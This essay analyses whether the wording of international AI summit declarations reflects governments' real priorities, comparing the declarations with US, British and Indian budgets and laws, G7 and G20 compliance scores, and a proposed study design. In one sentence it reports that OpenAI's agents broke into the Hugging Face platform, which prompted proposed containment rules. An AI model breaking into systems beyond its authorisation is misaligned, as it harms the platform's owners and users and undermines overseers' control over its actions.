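Signing a declaration usually requires little of a government. Those that endorsed the New Delhi declaration took on no legal duty or deadline, while refusing could have annoyed India. Budgets and laws show a government's priorities most clearly, but finance ministries and parliaments usually decide those, rather than the diplomats and technology officials who negotiate declarations.

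Omissions are even harder to interpret than wording. Governments may leave out a subject because they agree on it and see no need to repeat it, because they disagree and want to avoid a dispute, or because they are dealing with it elsewhere. The Paris statement excluded military AI, for example, but that doesn't mean its signatories had no interest in the subject. The New Delhi declaration didn't mention the UN's scientific panel on AI, although the General Assembly had already confirmed the panel's 40 members, according to an AFP report in the Oman Observer.

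A simple calculation shows how little an omission can prove. Suppose that a government that has lost interest in safety would sign a text without the word 95% of the time, and that a government that still cares would sign it 80% of the time. Someone who at first thought both equally likely should, after seeing the signature, put the chance of lost interest at:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

The signature barely changes the estimate, because a government would probably sign whether or not it still cared about safety. Spending can be more informative. If half of the governments that still care would increase their safety budget in a given year, but only a tenth of those that have lost interest would, then an increase raises the chance that a government still cares from 50% to 83%. These percentages are invented, but any evidence about a government's priorities is weak if governments with quite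 different priorities would have acted the same way.

### The United States: new wording, same budget

The United States signed the New Delhi declaration after declining to sign the Paris one, but this doesn't show that Washington had changed its mind about international cooperation. Michael Kratsios totally rejected global governance only a day before the New Delhi declaration was released.

That position is clearer in the bilateral declaration that the United States signed with India on the day of Kratsios's remark. The two governments promised an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to the Oman Observer. Negotiating with one partner instead of 89, the United States could get language much closer to what it wanted.

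American programmes fit the bilateral text well. Brookings describes an export programme that the US delegation presented in New Delhi, under which other countries would build their own AI services on American chips, cloud computing and models. It included export finance from several US agencies and a new Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, the government's overseas volunteer service. The programme also fits the New Delhi language on wider access to AI, but only if access can mean buying American technology. A poorer country could have signed the same passage hoping that other countries would share their technology.

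For safety, the best comparison is the budget of the US government centre that tests AI models. The centre had $10 million for 2024/25 and still receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Over the same period, the United States endorsed a leaders' declaration with 12 safety words at Seoul and then one with none in New Delhi. The budget stayed the same despite this change in wording, and it was small even when American leaders wrote about safety often.

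The centre has weakened in other ways. It has been renamed twice and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News reports that one director lost the job within days in April 2026 and the next resigned after a few months, leaving the centre without a permanent head. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will let politicians or the technology industry influence the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money. The same decision could therefore be a sign of lower or higher priority, so governments' actions need interpretation, just as the wording of their declarations does.

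Other parts of the American government have shown more interest. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Two months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to another bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

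President Trump chose a voluntary approach in September, asking companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them (ABC News). Only the executive branch endorses summit declarations, so even a sincere text would leave out what Congress wants.

### Britain: more money, but no new powers

Anyone who tracked only the wording would have seen the word "safety" disappear twice. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after it refused to sign the Paris declaration. A year later, the word was missing from the declaration that Britain endorsed in New Delhi.

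Judging by the institute's funding, the opposite seems true. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to ABC News. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for the institute to test new AI systems and develop technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 to reach an agreement in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The New Delhi declaration contains nothing about loss of control, so it would have been a poor guide to British policy nine months later.

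Burnham's concern doesn't prove that Britain had the same priorities in February, when Keir Starmer was prime minister, because events since then may have made the issue more urgent. The Straits Times reports that Burnham told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack the week before on Britain's work and pensions ministry. But the institute had been testing models since 2023, so the government's interest in dangerous systems didn't begin in November.

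British law gives a different picture from the budget. Ritchie and colleagues write that the government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of frontier AI but had not yet done so by mid-2025. In November 2026 the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models and depended on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grow louder.

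Safety would therefore rank high among Britain's priorities if a researcher measured them by spending, but much lower if they were measured by legislation. Perhaps ministers care about the risks but find it easier to fund tests than to force them on powerful foreign companies whose cooperation and investment they need.

### India: words and conduct that agree

The inference from wording to priorities works better for India. Its officials led the drafting of a declaration with 12 access words, far more than any earlier summit text. Singh and colleagues report that India also announced an expansion of its national computing capacity, with a target of 100,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) by the end of 2026. A reader of the declaration alone would correctly guess that the Indian government wanted more people to be able to build and use AI.

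The match is imperfect because setting a target for chips doesn't mean they are running yet, and the chips are for India, while the declaration promises access for all countries. Britain's actions also matched its words in 2023, when it hosted a summit on frontier risks and set up an institute to study them. Both governments were hosts, so the examples suggest that a declaration is a reasonable guide to the priorities of the government that drafted it, but they don't show that the other signatories shared them.

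Safety institutes may be an example of a summit declaration influencing governments beyond the hosts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies like Britain's in ten other countries. But several existed before the Seoul leaders called for them, and Britain often helped other countries set theirs up, so British advice and staff may have mattered more than the declaration.

### Do governments keep summit promises?

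A change in what governments promise is better evidence of a change in their priorities if they usually act on what they sign. Researchers have studied whether governments keep the promises they make at other summits. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has published annual reports since 1996 on whether members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, keep their leaders' promises. The university's G20 Research Group uses the same method.

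The analysts first list every commitment in a summit's documents. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, define a commitment as a "discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent". They then choose a small number to assess and search public sources for what each member did before the next summit. Each member receives one of three scores for each promise:

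- +1 for full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress
- −1 for no compliance, or for action against the promise

They average the scores and convert the result to a percentage:

percentage = 50 × (average score + 1)

At the 2025 G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, leaders promised to keep investing in programmes that help small firms adopt AI. Six of the eight members (the EU counts as one) scored +1, and the United States and Japan scored 0. The average was 0.75, which converts to 88%.

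The table shows the results for promises about AI in three recent reports. The first result comes from *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024), the second from *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025), and the last two from *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026).

| Summit | Promise | Average | United States | United Kingdom |
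|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 New Delhi 2023 | Promote cooperation on AI and discussion of its international governance | 100% | +1 | +1 |
| G7 Apulia 2024 | Ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% | +1 | +1 |
| G7 Kananaskis 2025 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% | 0 | +1 |
| G7 Kananaskis 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% | +1 | 0 |

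These scores are higher than the long-term average. Compliance with the 22 digital and AI promises that the G7 group has assessed averages 74%, slightly below the 78% for all subjects, according to *G7 France*, a collection of articles for the 2026 summit in Évian. The average was 97% for promises made in 2023 and 94% for those made in 2024.

The percentages also make compliance look better than it was, because partial compliance counts as half. The G7 averaged 80% across all 20 promises assessed after Kananaskis, but members fully kept their promises in 66% of cases. Of the 160 individual scores in van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's table, 106 were +1, 45 were 0 and 9 were −1.

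The assessed promises are also not a random sample. The analysts chose 20 of 148 promises from Kananaskis, 20 of 469 from Apulia and 13 of 174 from the 2024 G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro. Wu and Kaur explain that, to be chosen, a promise must be measurable and members must be able to make some progress on it within a year. These conditions are sensible, but they favour promises that are easier to keep.

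All 20 members, including Russia and the United States, received full marks for the 2023 AI promise, mostly because it required so little. Under Raina and Batra's rules, a member needed one action to promote cooperation and one to further discussion of international governance. Actions didn't have to be new, and verbally reaffirming the promise could count as promoting cooperation. Argentina's evidence included co-organising a seminar on web accessibility and AI. Because the scores are identical, they can't show which members cared most. They also partly measure talk, since attending a discussion counts as keeping a promise to discuss.

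A high score doesn't show that the summit caused the action either. The promise to "sustain" investment in AI for small firms implies that the programmes already existed, and governments have good reason to promise what they already plan to do. This is less of a problem for inferring priorities from wording, because a government that promises what it already planned still reveals its plans.

The American results are more useful because they show what happens when a government changes after signing. By December 2024 the United States scored 95% on the Apulia promises President Biden had made that June. Although the text of the promises stayed the same, its score had fallen to 75% by May 2025, four months into Trump's second term, while no other member's score fell, according to Rudolph and MacKellar.

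The United States scored 27% on the Rio promises, which were also made under Biden. This was the lowest score of any G20 member. It scored 73% on the Kananaskis promises, which Trump had agreed to. The comparison is imperfect because the two summits had different members and promises, but it suggests that a declaration is better evidence about the administration that signed it than about the country.

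None of the four AI commitments in the table is specifically about frontier AI, which limits what the research can show about safety and may also reflect what leaders now promise. Scott, in *G7 France*, counts 33 technology commitments by the G7 in 2024, more than 85% of them about AI, and 70 in 2025, just over 67% of them about AI. The number of AI commitments therefore rose from just under 30 to about 47 while their share of technology commitments fell, so an analyst could report the trend as either a rise or a fall.

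Applying the same method to the AI summits would require deciding what counts as a commitment. The Toronto researchers use a broader definition than the coding rules applied earlier to the summit declarations. One of the commitments they counted from Rio begins "We recognize the need for", wording that those rules exclude. Under the Toronto approach, the New Delhi declaration would probably have more than two commitments, though many would be too vague to score.

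### A stronger study

In a better study, the analyst would publish the word list and counting rules before the Geneva summit in June 2027. The list would include words that have replaced one another, such as "safe" and "secure". Two people would code the commitments separately.

The study would also compare drafts with the final text. The G20 Research Group did this for the Johannesburg declaration and found 136 commitments in the second draft and 195 in the final version, most of them weak. Negotiation can add promises as well as remove them, and an analyst can't tell which happened from the final text alone. For Geneva, the first draft would show what the Swiss hosts wanted, and later versions would show what other governments changed. Some drafts may be available through the EU's published papers or freedom-of-information requests.

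The analyst should follow the same governments over time to separate changes in priorities from changes in membership. The 26 countries from the original Bletchley list that also endorsed the New Delhi declaration are an obvious group to follow. The analyst should also record changes of president or prime minister, because the American compliance scores suggest that such a change can matter more than the declaration's text.

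The shared declaration can't explain differences between these governments, since in any year they have all endorsed the same words. The analyst therefore needs each government's own statements, such as budget speeches and national AI strategies, and should compare the same type of document every year. A suitable model is:

safety spending = country effect + year effect + b × safety rate + unexplained variation

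Here the safety rate is the frequency of safety words in a government's own statements that year. The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as Britain's larger budget. The year effect accounts for anything that affects all governments at once, including the summit host and major AI incidents. The coefficient *b* then shows whether governments spend more on safety in years when they write about it more than usual. Data on 26 countries over the five years from 2023 to 2027 would give 130 observations, compared with four declarations.

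The G7 Research Group has tried a related way of measuring priorities independently of the summit text. For its *G7 2026 Evian Summit Goals Meet and Set Report*, analysts took each member's goals from its national policy addresses and published them two days before the summit. Afterwards they judged how far the summit had met those goals. Because they had already published the goals, they couldn't adjust them to fit the final declaration.

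Analysing spending would require rules as strict as those for analysing words. The security part of Britain's October package includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in computer systems. Most of this £415 million pays for using AI to protect people from other threats, rather than for making AI itself safe. Counting all of it would make Britain's commitment to AI safety look more than three times as large as counting only the institute's funding.

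Governments often set budgets months before a summit, so the analyst should compare statements with spending in the year before, the same year and the year after. If spending changes first, the statements probably describe a decision already made. If the statements change first, they may have helped cause the change in spending, or both may follow from an earlier decision that took time to reach the budget.

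The analyst should also state in advance which results would count against the inference. One would be a value of *b* close to zero, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a meaningful link. Another would be a fall in safety words at Geneva while the same governments increased their safety budgets and gave their institutes stronger legal powers.
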